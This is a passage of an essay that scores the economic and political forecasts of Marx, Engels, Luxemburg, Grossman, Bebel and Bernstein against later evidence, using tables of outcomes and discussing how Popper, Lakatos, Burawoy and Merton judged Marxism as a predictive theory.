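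As capitalism spreads, however, it ruins the artisans and turns the peasants into wage workers, and so uses up its own customers. Industrial countries fight over those that remain, and once there are none left, accumulation has to stop. Luxemburg called this a theoretical limit and expected wars, slumps and revolts to end capitalism long before it was reached. In the 1890s, the English socialist Ernest Belfort Bax had used a similar idea to argue that socialists should oppose every colonial conquest, and even the liberation of Armenia from Turkish rule, because new markets would prolong capitalism.

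The missing buyers are the owners themselves. The last 10 can consist of extra machines and materials, which firms buy from each other, and of food and clothes for the workers they are about to hire. Luxemburg knew this answer but thought it absurd for firms to build machines only to build more machines. But firms also build machines to make goods for next year's larger workforce, so a closed economy can grow. If owners lose confidence and postpone their investments, the last 10 stays unsold and a slump begins. Luxemburg's argument therefore gives one reason for slumps but does not show that capitalism's growth has a limit.

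Luxemburg's theory fits the scramble for colonies before 1914 better than it fits later history. Most of the European empires dissolved between 1945 and 1965, yet the industrial countries grew faster in those decades than ever before and traded mainly with each other. West Germany and Japan, which had no colonies left, were among the fastest-growing. Her defenders can reply that capitalism is still far from its limit, since nearly half of the world's workers are still self-employed or work for their families. But in that case the theory gave no grounds in 1913 for expecting the end soon.

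### Grossman's thirty-fifth year

The Austrian Social Democrat Otto Bauer answered Luxemburg in 1913 with a numerical scheme in which capitalism grows without outside buyers. Constant capital starts at 200,000 and grows by 10 per cent a year because technology keeps improving. Variable capital starts at 100,000 and grows by 5 per cent a year, along with the population. Surplus value always equals variable capital. Bauer calculated four years of the scheme, and it balanced in each.

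In 1929 the Polish economist Henryk Grossman continued the calculation. Every year owners must use part of the surplus value to enlarge both kinds of capital at the required rates, and they can consume the rest. The figures in the table are in thousands.

| Year | Constant capital (c) | Variable capital (v), equal to surplus value (s) | Investment required | Left for owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
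| 1 | 200.0 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| 10 | 471.6 | 155.1 | 54.9 | 100.2 |
| 20 | 1,223.2 | 252.7 | 135.0 | 117.7 |
| 34 | 4,645.0 | 500.3 | 489.5 | 10.8 |
| 35 | 5,109.5 | 525.3 | 537.2 | −11.9 |

The owners' income rises for twenty years and then shrinks. In year 35 they cannot pay for the required investment even if they consume nothing. The reason is easy to see in symbols. The surplus value, which equals v, is too small when

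0.1c + 0.05v > v

or, after rearranging, when c/v is greater than 9.5. This ratio starts at 2 and is multiplied by 1.1/1.05 every year, so after n years the condition is

(1.1/1.05)ⁿ > 4.75

It first holds when n is 34, and since the count starts from year 1, this is year 35.

The result follows from the assumption that constant capital must grow twice as fast as the workforce for ever, whatever happens to profits. A higher rate of surplus value only delays the shortage. If surplus value were twice the wage bill from the start (s = 2v), the shortage would come in year 50. Slower investment removes it. If the owners let constant capital grow by 5 per cent instead of 10 in year 35, they need about 282,000 for investment and have about 244,000 left for their own consumption, and the economy can go on growing by 5 per cent a year. The quantity of machines and materials could still grow by 10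 per cent a year if they became 4.5 per cent cheaper every year. The workforce in Bauer's model also grows unrealistically fast, doubling about every fourteen years.

Grossman knew that his scheme left out a great deal, and he spent much of his book on the forces that interrupt the breakdown, such as cheaper machines, investment abroad and slumps that destroy capital. He expected recurrent crises that would become harder to overcome. His book looked prophetic because it appeared in the year of the Wall Street crash, but year 1 of the scheme does not correspond to any real year, so nobody could have used it to predict when a crash would happen.

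### What happened to the economy

The long fall in prices ended in 1896, a little over a year before Bernstein's article. German industrial output roughly doubled between 1895 and 1913, with pauses after 1900 and 1907. The century ended without the victory Bebel had hoped for in 1871.

His forecast of 1911 did better. War came less than three years later, and the powers called up more than sixty million men. Several hundred thousand German civilians died of hunger and related illness, and by 1923 inflation had made the mark worthless. He was wrong about unemployment during the war, when factories were short of workers. Capitalism fell in Russia, while elsewhere emperors lost their thrones but owners kept their property. Germany also partly tested Bernstein's warning, because the Social Democrats took office during a collapse. They protected production and left private ownership alone, much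 as Bernstein had thought a government in that position would have to.

The slump that began in 1929 is the best evidence for the Erfurt Programme. Output in the United States fell by more than a quarter in four years, and about a quarter of its workers lost their jobs. Six million Germans were out of work in early 1932. Banks failed across Europe and America in 1931, and lenders called in their money from one country after another. Bernstein had allowed for such a panic in 1898 as the exception to his view, but he underestimated how easily it could happen. Credit spread the slump, as Luxemburg had argued it would.

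The slump did not bring workers to power. In Germany the two workers' parties, the Social Democrats and the Communists, fought each other, and Adolf Hitler's government banned both in 1933. In the United States, Sweden and elsewhere, governments insured bank deposits, spent money on public works and extended social insurance, and private ownership survived.

After 1945 crises stopped getting worse. Western European output per head grew by about 4 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, roughly three times as fast as before 1914. The slump of 2008–09, the deepest since the war in most rich countries, cut American output by about 4 per cent. Governments and central banks had learned from the 1930s to lend to failing banks and to run deficits. Capitalism may have survived only because governments intervened, as defenders of the theory can argue, but the Erfurt forecast was about capitalism as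 it actually existed, and governments had already begun to regulate and insure in the 1880s.

| Forecast | Trend | Consequence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels, 1886: permanent depression in England, then a revolt of the unemployed | False: recovery by 1889 | Impossible to score, since the condition was not met | False |
| Erfurt Programme, 1891: crises grow more extensive and more devastating and make private ownership unworkable | Partly true: until the 1930s, but not since 1945 | False | Impossible to score: no date |
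| Bernstein, 1898: no general crises of the old kind in the near future, and no collapse | False: general crises in 1900, 1907 and 1929 | True: capitalism survived all three | False: the first came within two years or so |
| Bebel, 1911: European war, economic ruin and the end of bourgeois society | True: war, hunger and bankruptcy | Partly true: only in Russia | Impossible to score: no date |
| Luxemburg, 1913: growth fails as non-capitalist buyers disappear | False: fastest growth after the empires ended | Impossible to score | Impossible to score: no date |

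### August 1914

The leaders of the Second International also expected workers' parties to act together if a war broke out. The Social Democratic Party of Germany had declared at Erfurt that workers in all capitalist countries had the same interests, and that it was united with class-conscious workers everywhere. At Stuttgart in 1907 the International resolved that its parties should do all they could to prevent a war. If one came anyway, they should work to end it quickly and use the crisis to hasten the fall of capitalism. Some French delegates wanted a commitment to a general strike. The Germans refused, and the resolution left each party to choose its own methods.

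In the last week of July 1914 German Social Democrats held large demonstrations against war. The International's leaders met in Brussels and called a congress in Paris for 9 August, but it never took place. On 3 August the party's Reichstag deputies decided by 78 votes to 14 to support the government's request for war credits, and the next day all of them, including the 14, voted for the credits in the chamber. The French socialists voted for their own government's credits on the same day, and two of them soon joined the cabinet. The Serbian and Russian socialists in parliament refused to vote for war credits.

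Some deputies feared that the government would ban the party again. Many believed that Germany was defending itself against the tsar, whom Marx and Engels had taught them to regard as the chief enemy of revolution in Europe. Bebel, who died in 1913, had said in the Reichstag in 1904 that even old men like him would shoulder a rifle if Germany were attacked. Bernstein had given a more general reason in 1899, when he wrote that a worker who can vote, and whose community educates his children and protects his health, "has a fatherland", whereas Marx and Engels had written in the *Manifesto* that workers have no country. Bernstein voted for the credits in 1914 but turned against the war the following year.

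The expectation of joint action failed at once and in the largest parties. This failure was separate from the economic one, since either joint action or a collapse could have happened without the other. But the two were connected in the theory, because someone had to take over after the collapse. The misery that Bebel had predicted reached Germany in the last years of the war, and in April 1917 the opponents of the war credits formed their own party. When the Kaiser fell in November 1918, the workers had two socialist parties and soon a third, and within two months some workers were shooting at each other in Berlin.

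## Forecasts that fared better, from large firms to world war

Marx and Engels also expected large firms to absorb small ones, trade to reach every country, more and more people to work for wages, slumps to recur, and Germany to fight a world war. Defenders of the theory usually cite these forecasts, and all of them came true at least in part. How much credit the theory deserves depends on whether people who did not hold it expected the same things.

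### Large firms

In chapter 32 of *Capital*, Marx predicted a "constantly diminishing number of the magnates of capital". This was a bolder forecast in 1867 than it seems now. Adam Smith had dismissed large companies because he thought their managers would always be careless and wasteful, as Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026) recall in *Business Concentration around the World*.

The United States has the most detailed long record, because its tax authority has published tables of corporations by size since 1918. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used these tables and other historical sources to estimate how much the largest corporations held.

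| Measure | Early figure | Late figure |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of corporations, share of assets | 70% (1931) | 97% (2018) |
| Top 0.1% of corporations, share of assets | 47% (early 1930s) | 88% (2018) |
| Top 1% of corporations, share of sales | 60% (1959) | 80% (2018) |
| Top 1% of corporations, share of net income | 60% (1918) | 79% (1974) |
| Largest 100 manufacturers, share of manufacturing assets | about 20% (1909) | over 50% (1970s) |

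Concentration rose faster in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services and shops afterwards. Farming lagged behind, with the top 1 per cent of agricultural corporations holding 33 per cent of the sector's corporate assets in the 1930s and 47 per cent in the 2010s. Concentration also rose in other rich countries. In the six for which Ma and colleagues have sales figures, including Germany and France, the top 1 per cent of firms typically made about half of all sales in the 1950s and about 80 per cent in the 2010s.

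Marx's main explanation was that large firms produce more cheaply. Suppose a mill spends £1,000 a year on buildings and machines, plus £1 in cotton and wages for each bale of cloth. A mill that makes 1,000 bales spends £2 on each, while one that makes 10,000 spends £1.10 and can undersell its rival. This argument doesn't depend on labour being the source of value. Charles Babbage had explained the growth of large factories in a similar way in 1832, and the French socialist Victor Considerant warned in the 1840s that a few great capitalists would soon dominate industry. Kwon and colleagues also list Alfred Marshall, a leading British economist of the next generation who did not share Marx's theory of value, among those who thought the growing weight of large firms might last.

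Marx gave another reason that did come from his theory of value. In *Capital Vol. III Part III* he argued that a falling rate of profit speeds up concentration by ruining small capitalists. American concentration rose for a century, but Kwon and colleagues found no long-run trend in profit as a share of sales. Their measure differs from Marx's rate of profit, so the finding does not refute him, but it gives no sign that large firms needed falling profits to grow.

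Big firms are not always monopolies. Ma and colleagues mention a fairly small rental company near the University of Chicago that has almost no competitors in its neighbourhood, and so probably has more power over prices than most branches of Starbucks. A national chain can also make a local market more competitive by opening a branch. Marx expected the magnates to "usurp and monopolise" all the advantages of growth, and figures on the size of firms are not enough to show whether they have.

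### Small firms and the salaried middle class

Marx was right about large firms' share of business but wrong about the number of owners. The United States had 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1 per cent grew from about 4,600 firms to about 58,000. Some of the increase came from existing businesses incorporating. To check that the growing number of corporations did not explain the rise in concentration, Kwon and colleagues also tracked the share of the 5,000 largest businesses, which rose in a similar way. The American record supports both Bernstein's 1898 point about the number of firms and Parvus's point about their weight. Millions of small firms survived, but by 2018 the bottom 99 per cent of corporations held only 3 per cent of corporate assets.

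Except in shops and wholesalers, jobs did not become concentrated in large firms as sales did. According to Ma and colleagues, the 1 per cent of firms with the most employees provided roughly half of all employment throughout the twentieth century. They suggest that large firms, especially in manufacturing, grew by automating instead of hiring. This fits Marx's account of mechanisation but weakens the next step in his argument, that large-scale production would gather workers together and teach them to act as one. About half of workers still work for the smaller 99 per cent of firms.

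Large firms can also have many owners. *The Marxian Theory of Concentration*, a hostile critique, claims that statistics of incomes and fortunes "utterly contradict" Marx. That is an overstatement, because the richest Americans have increased their share of wealth since about 1980. But for much of the twentieth century, the share held by the rich fell in western Europe and the United States while firms there kept getting larger.

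Marx closed chapter 32 with a footnote that quotes the *Manifesto* on small manufacturers, shopkeepers, artisans and peasants, who "perish and disappear in the face of Modern Industry". Many did disappear, especially the peasants. But large firms and governments also hired managers, engineers, accountants and teachers, who earned salaries and often had authority over other workers. In 1900 about one American worker in ten was a professional, a manager or the owner of a business other than a farm. More than four in ten now have professional or managerial jobs, although the categories have changed. In a manuscript of the early 1860s Marx criticised Ricardo for forgetting that the middle classes kept increasing, but he left the point out of chapter 32, where it would have complicated his argument.

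### World trade

The *Manifesto* (1848) describes factory owners who use raw materials from the remotest regions and sell in every quarter of the world. It calls cheap goods the artillery with which the bourgeoisie "batters down all Chinese walls". Marx and Engels were partly describing what they could already see, since Britain had forced China to open more ports in 1842, but they also expected the process to continue until every nation had to adopt capitalist production or perish.

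The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that exports of goods were about 5 per cent of world output in 1870 and 9 per cent in 1929. They fell to 5.5 per cent by 1950, after a slump, high tariffs and another world war, and then rose to 17 per cent by 1998. The predicted growth in trade therefore happened, but with a reversal that lasted a generation.

Many liberals of the 1840s also expected free trade to spread everywhere. Richard Cobden, who led the campaign against the Corn Laws, thought it would make nations friendlier too. The *Manifesto* agreed, claiming that differences and hostility between peoples were vanishing daily because of free trade and the world market, and that workers' rule would make them vanish faster. In 1914 Britain and Germany went to war although they were among each other's best customers.

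### Wage labour

Marx expected the working class to grow without limit as small owners lost their property. The Swiss economist Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi had already written in 1819 that society was tending to separate every kind of property from every kind of labour, and Marx quoted him in chapter 32. John Stuart Mill, in later editions of his *Principles of Political Economy*, instead expected partnerships of workers to gradually replace wage employment. Marx was right, and this is a better success for him than the growth of trade because a leading economist had publicly forecast something different.

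The International Labour Organization (ILO) now estimates the share of workers who are employees for most countries. Our World in Data's *Share of workers who are employees vs. GDP per capita* (2026) defines employees as people whose contracts give them pay that does not depend directly on the employer's revenue. Some countries also count owners who run their own incorporated firms. The category is much wider than Marx's factory workers, since it includes surgeons and chief executives. Marx and Engels partly anticipated this in the *Manifesto*, where they wrote that doctors, lawyers and scientists were becoming paid wage labourers. Most American doctors are employees today.

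| Place | Employees as share of workers | Year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 93.9% | 2023 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 36.6% | 2019 |
| Mali | 14.6% | 2023 |
| Low-income countries, men | 25.6% | about 2025 |
| Low-income countries, women | 12.9% | about 2025 |

The American and Malian figures come from Trading Economics' *United States* (2026) and *Mali* (2025), the lower-middle-income figure from IndexMundi's *Lower middle income*, and the last two from *Opportunities in the world of work* (2025). Worldwide, 1.6 billion people worked for a wage or salary and 1.5 billion worked in farming or self-employment, according to a 2013 World Bank report quoted by Global Dashboard, a blog on development policy. After more than a century and a half, the forecast has come true almost completely in rich countries, but it is only about half true of the world.

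The shift from farm work to formal employment may not be complete soon. Agriculture's share of world employment fell from 38.5 to 26.1 per cent between 2003 and 2023, but manufacturing's share stayed at around 14 per cent, according to *Opportunities in the world of work*. People who leave the land often go into services and become street vendors or casual labourers. At the start of the century, economic growth of 1 per cent brought a 0.5 per cent rise in formal jobs, but since 2015 it has brought a rise of only 0.38 per cent. The United Nations' *Decent work and employment* puts informal employment in sub-Saharan Africa at nearly nine workers in ten in 2024.

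A defender of Marx can fairly count street vendors as part of the reserve army, but the forecast would then be almost impossible to disprove. People who found steady jobs would confirm the growth of wage labour, and those who did not would confirm the growth of the reserve army.

### Recurring crises

Britain's commercial crises from 1825 to 1866 came nine to twelve years apart, so Marx's ten-year cycle fitted the evidence he had. The banker Samuel Jones Loyd, later Lord Overstone, had already described in 1837 how trade moved from calm through confidence and excitement to collapse and back to calm. The French physician Clément Juglar published a statistical study of periodic crises in 1862, five years before *Capital*.

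Marx tried to explain the length of the cycle by how long machines last. If many firms buy new equipment in the same boom, they will need to replace it at about the same time. In March 1858 he asked Engels how often Manchester firms renewed their machinery. Engels answered that they usually wrote off 7.5 per cent of its value a year, which gave a life of a little over thirteen years. Marx thought this close enough to the interval between crises. The explanation is plausible and draws on facts about factories, but it does not rely on surplus value.

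In the French edition of *Capital* (1872–75), Marx added that the cycle's length of ten or eleven years was not fixed and that he expected it to shorten. The crisis of 1873 came only seven years after the previous one, but he was wrong over the longer run. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, puts the average time between business peaks at about four years from 1854 to 1919 and over six years since 1945. These figures include mild downturns that Marx would not have called general crises, so they are a better guide to the change in cycle length than to the length itself.

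Recessions have also lost whatever regularity they had. Twelve began in the United States between 1948 and 2020, at intervals of eighteen months to twelve years. Covid-19 and the government lockdowns meant to slow it caused the last one. *Opportunities in the world of work* describes the pandemic's short-term effect on unemployment worldwide as more severe than that of the 2008–09 financial crisis. But recovery was fast, helped by large government spending.

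Rich countries had almost no banking crises between 1945 and the early 1970s, when governments controlled lending and the movement of money across borders. The crises then returned, and Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia of the International Monetary Fund counted 151 systemic banking crises worldwide between 1970 and 2017. Marx was therefore right that crises would keep recurring, at least where governments left finance fairly free. Engels briefly gave up this forecast in 1886, when he thought a permanent depression had replaced the cycle of booms and crises.

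### Engels's world war

Engels made the most impressive forecast in December 1887, in an introduction to a pamphlet by his late friend Sigismund Borkheim on Prussia's collapse before Napoleon in 1806. In January 1888 the party's newspaper in exile, *Der Sozialdemokrat*, also printed the half of the introduction containing the forecast, under a heading that means "What Awaits Europe", according to the editors' note to Engels's *Introduction to Sigismund Borkheim's Pamphlet, In Memory of the German Blood-and-Thunder Patriots*. Engels thought the only war left for Germany to fight was a world war, which would come when the arms race reached its climax. The table compares the details in his *Introduction to Borkheim* with what happened.

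| Forecast of 1887 | 1914 to 1918 |
|---|---|
| Eight to ten million soldiers fight | More than sixty million men called up; nine to ten million killed |
| The war lasts three to four years | Four years and three months |
| Famine and disease over the whole continent | Hunger in Germany, Austria and Russia; typhus in Serbia and Russia; some countries stayed neutral |
| Trade, industry and credit break down, ending in general bankruptcy | German, Austrian, Hungarian and Russian money lost almost all its value by the early 1920s; British and French industry kept going |
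| Crowns roll into the gutter by the dozen | The Russian and Austrian monarchies and all 22 German ones fell |
| Nobody can foresee who will win | Germany and its allies lost, after the United States joined the other side |
| By the end, workers have won or their victory is inevitable | Lasting victory only in Russia |

Engels wrote of eight to ten million soldiers at each other's throats, which underestimated the armies several times over. The website Left Voice, which defends him as a strategist, counts this figure among his successes because it nearly matches the number of dead. His estimate of the war's length was very good. In a letter of January 1888, which Left Voice quotes, he argued that a quick decision was impossible because France had strong fortifications on its frontiers and around Paris, and nobody could take Russia by storm. He thought a long war might cause an upheaval inside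 Germany.

Engels owed this forecast more to years of studying armies than to the theory of surplus value, and others reached similar conclusions without Marx. Helmuth von Moltke, who had commanded the Prussian army in 1870, warned the Reichstag in May 1890 that the next war might last seven years or thirty. In 1898 Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker, predicted trench warfare, deadlock, famine and revolution. Within Engels's circle, Kautsky argued in 1892 that war had become more destructive because industry now depended on uninterrupted trade. But Engels wrote before Moltke and Bloch, and many generals went on planning for a short war until 1914. Marx also deserves credit for warning German workers in 1870 that annexing Alsace and Lorraine would drive France into an alliance with Russia, which the two countries concluded in the early 1890s.

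Engels declared only one result of the war "absolutely certain": general exhaustion and the creation of the conditions for the workers' final victory. He wrote that the war might push the socialists into the background for a time, but that by its end their victory would be either achieved or inevitable. He was most confident about the part of his forecast that turned out worst. Left Voice argues that the conditions did appear, in Russia, Germany, Hungary, Finland and Italy. Workers in all these countries revolted or came close to it, but the victory Engels had promised lasted only in Russia.

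Engels had been more careful in private. In September 1886 he told Bebel that a war would set the movement back all over Europe, stir up chauvinism and leave socialists to start again afterwards, though on a more favourable basis. This forecast fits August 1914 better than any resolution the International's congresses passed.

### Trends and endings

| Forecast | Trend | Consequence (workers take power) | Timing |
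|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms dominate, 1867 | True for sales and assets | False | Impossible to score: no date |
| Small owners disappear, 1848 | Partly true: peasants and artisans declined, but small firms survived | False | Impossible to score: no date |
| Trade covers the world, 1848 | True, with a reversal between 1929 and 1950 | False | Impossible to score: no date |
| Wage labour spreads, 1848 and 1867 | Partly true: almost complete in rich countries, about half of workers worldwide | False | Impossible to score: no date |
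| Crises recur about every ten years, 1867 | True | False | Partly true: regular until the 1860s, irregular since |
| World war, 1887 | True | Partly true: only in Russia | True for its length; he gave no date for its outbreak |

None of these trends has to end capitalism. Firms can grow and slumps can recur for as long as there are firms and markets. Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end depended on a separate claim, that workers would unite to dispossess the few remaining owners. Large firms and wage labour have spread very far in the United States, but no workers' party has ever come close to governing there.

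## What the forecasts share and how their failures were explained

The table lists the main forecasts by date, with the three scores for each. Growing misery has three rows, one for each reading. Grossman's scheme is left out because its years don't correspond to calendar years. Bernstein's forecast comes last, as a comparison, because he was arguing against the others.

| Forecast | Trend | Consequence | Timing |
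|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis by 1847 brings Corn Law repeal and the Charter (Engels, 1845) | True | Partly true | True |
| Crisis in 1852–53 brings revolution in England (Engels, 1845) | True | False | False |
| Foreign competition leaves most English workers without jobs (Engels, 1845) | True | False | False |
| Revolution comes first in the industrial countries (1847) | False | Impossible to score | False |
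| German bourgeois revolution, then a workers' one (1848) | True | False | Partly true |
| Real wages fall (1848) | False | Impossible to score | False |
| Small owners disappear (1848) | Partly true | False | Impossible to score |
| Trade covers the world (1848) | True | False | Impossible to score |
| Wage labour spreads (1848, 1867) | Partly true | False | Impossible to score |
| Workers' share of output falls (1849) | Partly true | False | False |
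| Revolution soon revives in France (1850) | False | Impossible to score | False |
| New crisis in 1852 brings revolution (1850, renewed 1857) | True | False | False |
| Rate of profit falls (1860s) | Partly true | Partly true | Impossible to score |
| Large firms dominate (1867) | True | False | Impossible to score |
| Crises recur every ten years or so (1867) | True | False | Partly true |
| Insecurity grows (1867, 1891) | Partly true | False | False |
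| General crisis approaching (1873) | True | Impossible to score | True |
| Revolution begins in Russia (1877) | True | Partly true | False |
| Russian commune becomes a starting point for communism (1882) | Impossible to score | Impossible to score | Impossible to score |
| Permanent depression in England (Engels, 1886) | False | Impossible to score | False |
| World war (Engels, 1887) | True | Partly true | True |
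| Rising vote brings the German party to power (Engels, 1891) | True | False | False |
| Crises grow ever more devastating (Erfurt, 1891) | Partly true | False | Impossible to score |
| Russian workers take power, but lose it without help from Europe (Trotsky, 1906) | True | False | Impossible to score |
| Workers' parties act together against a war (1907) | False | Impossible to score | False |
| War, ruin and the end of bourgeois society (Bebel, 1911) | True | Partly true | Impossible to score |
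| Growth fails for lack of outside buyers (Luxemburg, 1913) | False | Impossible to score | Impossible to score |
| *No general crises soon, and no collapse (Bernstein, 1898)* | False | True | False |

Excluding Bernstein, there are 27 forecasts. Of the 26 trends that can be scored, 14 came true and 6 came partly true. Of the 19 consequences, none came true in full and 5 came partly true. These totals depend on how one divides the claims. For example, merging the three readings of misery would remove two rows, but the gap between trends and consequences is too wide for that to matter.

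The five partial successes are weaker than they look. Three of them rest on one event, the Russian revolution of 1917. The fourth is the repeal of the Corn Laws, which Parliament passed a year before the crisis that was supposed to cause it. The fifth is that slumps followed the fall in the rate of profit, but capitalism did not end.

Nearly all the errors in timing put events too early, and no dated event in the table came before its date. The crisis expected in 1852 came five years late, and the Russian revolution forty. If Marx and Engels's errors had been random, some events should have come earlier than predicted, so hope seems to have shortened their estimates. Ten of the forecasts have no checkable date, including those about large firms, trade and wage labour, which are among the most accurate about trends.

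Bernstein, by contrast, correctly predicted that capitalism would not collapse, but partly because he wrongly expected no general crises.

### Four faults

Engels based his forecast for the German Social Democrats on a short run of elections. Projections from so few figures were open to doubt because they changed with the starting year. Suppose someone in 1893 had worked out the vote's average yearly growth and carried it forward to 1900. Starting from 1877 gives 3.1 million votes, from 1884 4.5 million, and from 1881, when the ban had pushed the vote to its lowest point, 4.9 million. The party polled 3.0 million in 1903.

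Marx named the forces that could offset a fall in the rate of profit but never said how strong they were. He estimated that in spinning, c/v had risen from 1 to 7 since the early eighteenth century. If s/v had stayed at 1, the rate of profit would have fallen from 50 to 12.5 per cent. For the rate to stay at 50 per cent, s/v would have had to rise to 4, so that workers earned their wages in a fifth of the day instead of half. Without an estimate of how far s/v had risen over the same period, he couldn't tell whether the rate had risen or fallen.

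In 1857 Marx and Engels predicted a political result from an economic trend. They could use prices, bankruptcies and bank reserves to judge whether the crisis had come, but they had no similar way to judge whether workers were ready to act. Marx blamed Ernest Jones for the lack of an English workers' party, though its absence was evidence against the forecast.

In 1911, after his earlier dates for the collapse had passed, Bebel told the Reichstag that it had only been postponed. A forecaster may fairly change a date if he explains the error and makes a new claim that can fail, as Engels did in 1892 when he lengthened the trade cycle. Bebel did not tell his listeners why the earlier dates had been wrong, so he could have kept postponing the collapse indefinitely if the war had not come.

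### Popper on prophecy

Better estimates would have fixed some of these faults, but the philosopher Karl Popper thought the whole enterprise was mistaken. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he argued that scientific predictions are normally conditional. For example, if goods are short, the government controls prices and nobody effectively punishes offenders, a black market will develop. A forecaster can drop the "if" once he knows that the condition holds, as a doctor does when he has diagnosed scarlet fever and predicts a rash.

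Popper thought this method could give long-range forecasts only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. Astronomers can predict eclipses because empty space isolates the solar system from outside interference. Society is neither isolated nor repetitive. New discoveries, for example, keep creating situations that nobody has met before. Popper therefore regarded a forecast of revolution as a prophecy, which might come true by accident.

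The scores partly support Popper. The trade cycle is the nearest thing to a repetitive system in Marx's economics, and he based his best-timed forecast, made in January 1873, on it. But the growth of large firms does not repeat itself, and Marx's forecast of it held for more than a century. He had identified a lasting cause, the lower costs of large-scale production. Popper could rightly answer that Marx had no way of knowing it would last, but that makes the forecast risky rather than accidental. Popper's argument is much stronger for the political consequences, because Marx had no tested rule connecting a slump or a falling wage share with a change of government.

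Popper called Marx "a false prophet" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), according to an article from the Mises Institute, a free-market think tank, but he mainly objected to prophecy as a method, partly for a political reason. Revolutions cause great suffering, and he argued that people can justify it only if they already know that a better society will follow, which depends on prophecy. Marx had also predicted that dispossessing the capitalists would be far less violent and protracted than the rise of capitalism, and Popper doubted that many Marxists still considered this prediction a success. The Russian civil war alone killed millions of people.

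Popper also criticized how Marxists responded when a forecast failed. In his lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) recalled being a student in Vienna in 1919, when a Marxist could find his theory confirmed on every page of the newspaper, including in what the paper left out. That same year astronomers confirmed Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight, and Popper was struck by how easily they could have refuted it. He concluded that a confirmation counts only if the theory ran a real risk of being wrong.

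By this standard Marx's early theory was scientific, since Popper accepts that its predictions were testable and failed. He blames Marx's followers, who reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed. Kautsky's 1899 shift from physical to social misery fits this description. Engels's admission of 1895 and Gramsci's article of 1917 don't, because both men said plainly that the forecast had been wrong. Both kept the theory, however, and Popper never established that they should have given it up.

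### Lakatos and the surprising fact

Scientists do not give up a good theory at the first contrary fact either. Imre Lakatos built his philosophy of science on this point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he described a theory as a research programme with a "hard core", which its supporters refuse to abandon, and a "protective belt" of further assumptions, which they adjust. For example, when a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and supposes that an unknown planet is pulling on it.

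This is legitimate if the adjustment leads to something new, such as a planet that astronomers then find. Lakatos called a programme progressive if it predicts facts that nobody expected, as Halley did when he calculated the return of his comet. He called it degenerating if its supporters only invent explanations for what has already happened. He thought Marxism had never successfully predicted a "stunning novel fact", and gave four bold predictions that failed:

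- The working class would become absolutely poorer.
- The first socialist revolution would come in the most industrial society.
- Socialist societies would have no revolutions.
- Socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with one another.

Marxists explained away the rising standard of living, the revolution in Russia, the revolts in Berlin, Budapest and Prague, and the quarrel between Russia and China, in each case after the fact.

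The first two failures match the scores above. The other two concern socialist states, but the fourth has a basis in the *Manifesto*, which promised that hostility between nations would end when hostility between classes did. China invaded Vietnam in 1979, six years after the talk. Oddly Influenced's *blind spot immiseration* (2026), a blog post, accepts that workers in England and Germany are better off than they were in the early factories, but objects that Lakatos makes the forecast about misery simpler than it was. The forecast did have several readings, but whichever one is right, workers have not revolted and ended capitalism.

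Engels's 1887 forecast of a world war is the obvious test of Lakatos's claim that Marxism never successfully predicted a surprising fact. The forecast was largely successful, and it was surprising because Prussia had won its last two wars in a matter of weeks and months. But Engels drew it from his study of armies, and Marxist theory supplied only the workers' victory at the end. The Charnel-House defends this part by arguing that the war did create the conditions for a workers' victory, whether or not anyone acted on them. Engels, however, had promised more than conditions. The case shows that a Marxist could predict a surprising fact, but not that the theory predicted it.

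Lakatos overlooked a better counterexample in Trotsky, who based his 1906 forecast about Russia on a Marxist analysis of classes. Most Marxists of the time disagreed with the forecast. So Lakatos was not entirely right to call the explanation of why revolution came first in Russia an afterthought.

A Wikipedia article also titled *Imre Lakatos* reports another reply, that the Marxist theory of colonial exploitation predicted the rise of monopolies. This reply is less convincing because Marx had forecast the growth of large firms in 1867, and American trusts and German cartels were already familiar when Lenin published his theory of imperialism in 1917.

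### Burawoy's reply

The sociologist Michael Burawoy (1990), in *Marxism as Science*, accepted Lakatos's test and argued that Marxism passes it, with some qualifications. He took the hard core to be Marx's general account of how economic development drives history. In his view, each generation of Marxists added a theory to explain a fact that did not fit. Trotsky explained why revolution could come early in Russia, and Gramsci explained why it did not come in the West. Burawoy treated Soviet state dogma as a departure from this pattern because its theorists had stopped responding to events.

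This is a fair description of how the best Marxist writers worked, and Trotsky meets the requirement of a new prediction. Gramsci is a harder case because his account of what protects Western governments in a crisis, though useful, solves the problem by lowering the expectation of revolution. Marx had expected advanced capitalism to be the easiest to overthrow, but after Gramsci a Marxist might expect it to be the hardest. Later Marxists learned a good deal about why capitalism lasts, and this was evidence against the original forecast.

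Burawoy could accept this because he was not trying to rescue Marx. Marcel Paret, in *For an organic public sociology*, quotes him writing in 1977 that Marx was human and dead, and "doesn't have to be saved". In *Sociological Marxism*, Burawoy and Wright (2000) distinguish people who propagate Marxism as a complete worldview from those who want to rebuild it. A sociologist who rebuilds it can keep Marx's analysis of class and drop his account of how capitalism ends. That is a sensible way to do sociology, but the successes of that sociology are then not evidence for the forecast.

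### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Workers and governments could read Marx's predictions and respond to them. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton described what he called the self-defeating prediction, one that proves false because people hear it and change course. An example from Econlib, an online economics library, is that warnings of mass starvation spurred the research that raised harvests. Merton's own example was Marx's prediction of growing misery. He suggested that socialist agitation in the nineteenth century had encouraged workers to organise and bargain together, and that this had slowed or even prevented that misery.

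The claim that the forecast defeated itself needs its own evidence, because an ordinary error would look much the same without close study. If the forecast led people to prevent what it predicted, wages should have improved after it became widely known, and improved more where agitation was strongest. People who acted on it should also have left some record of their reasons.

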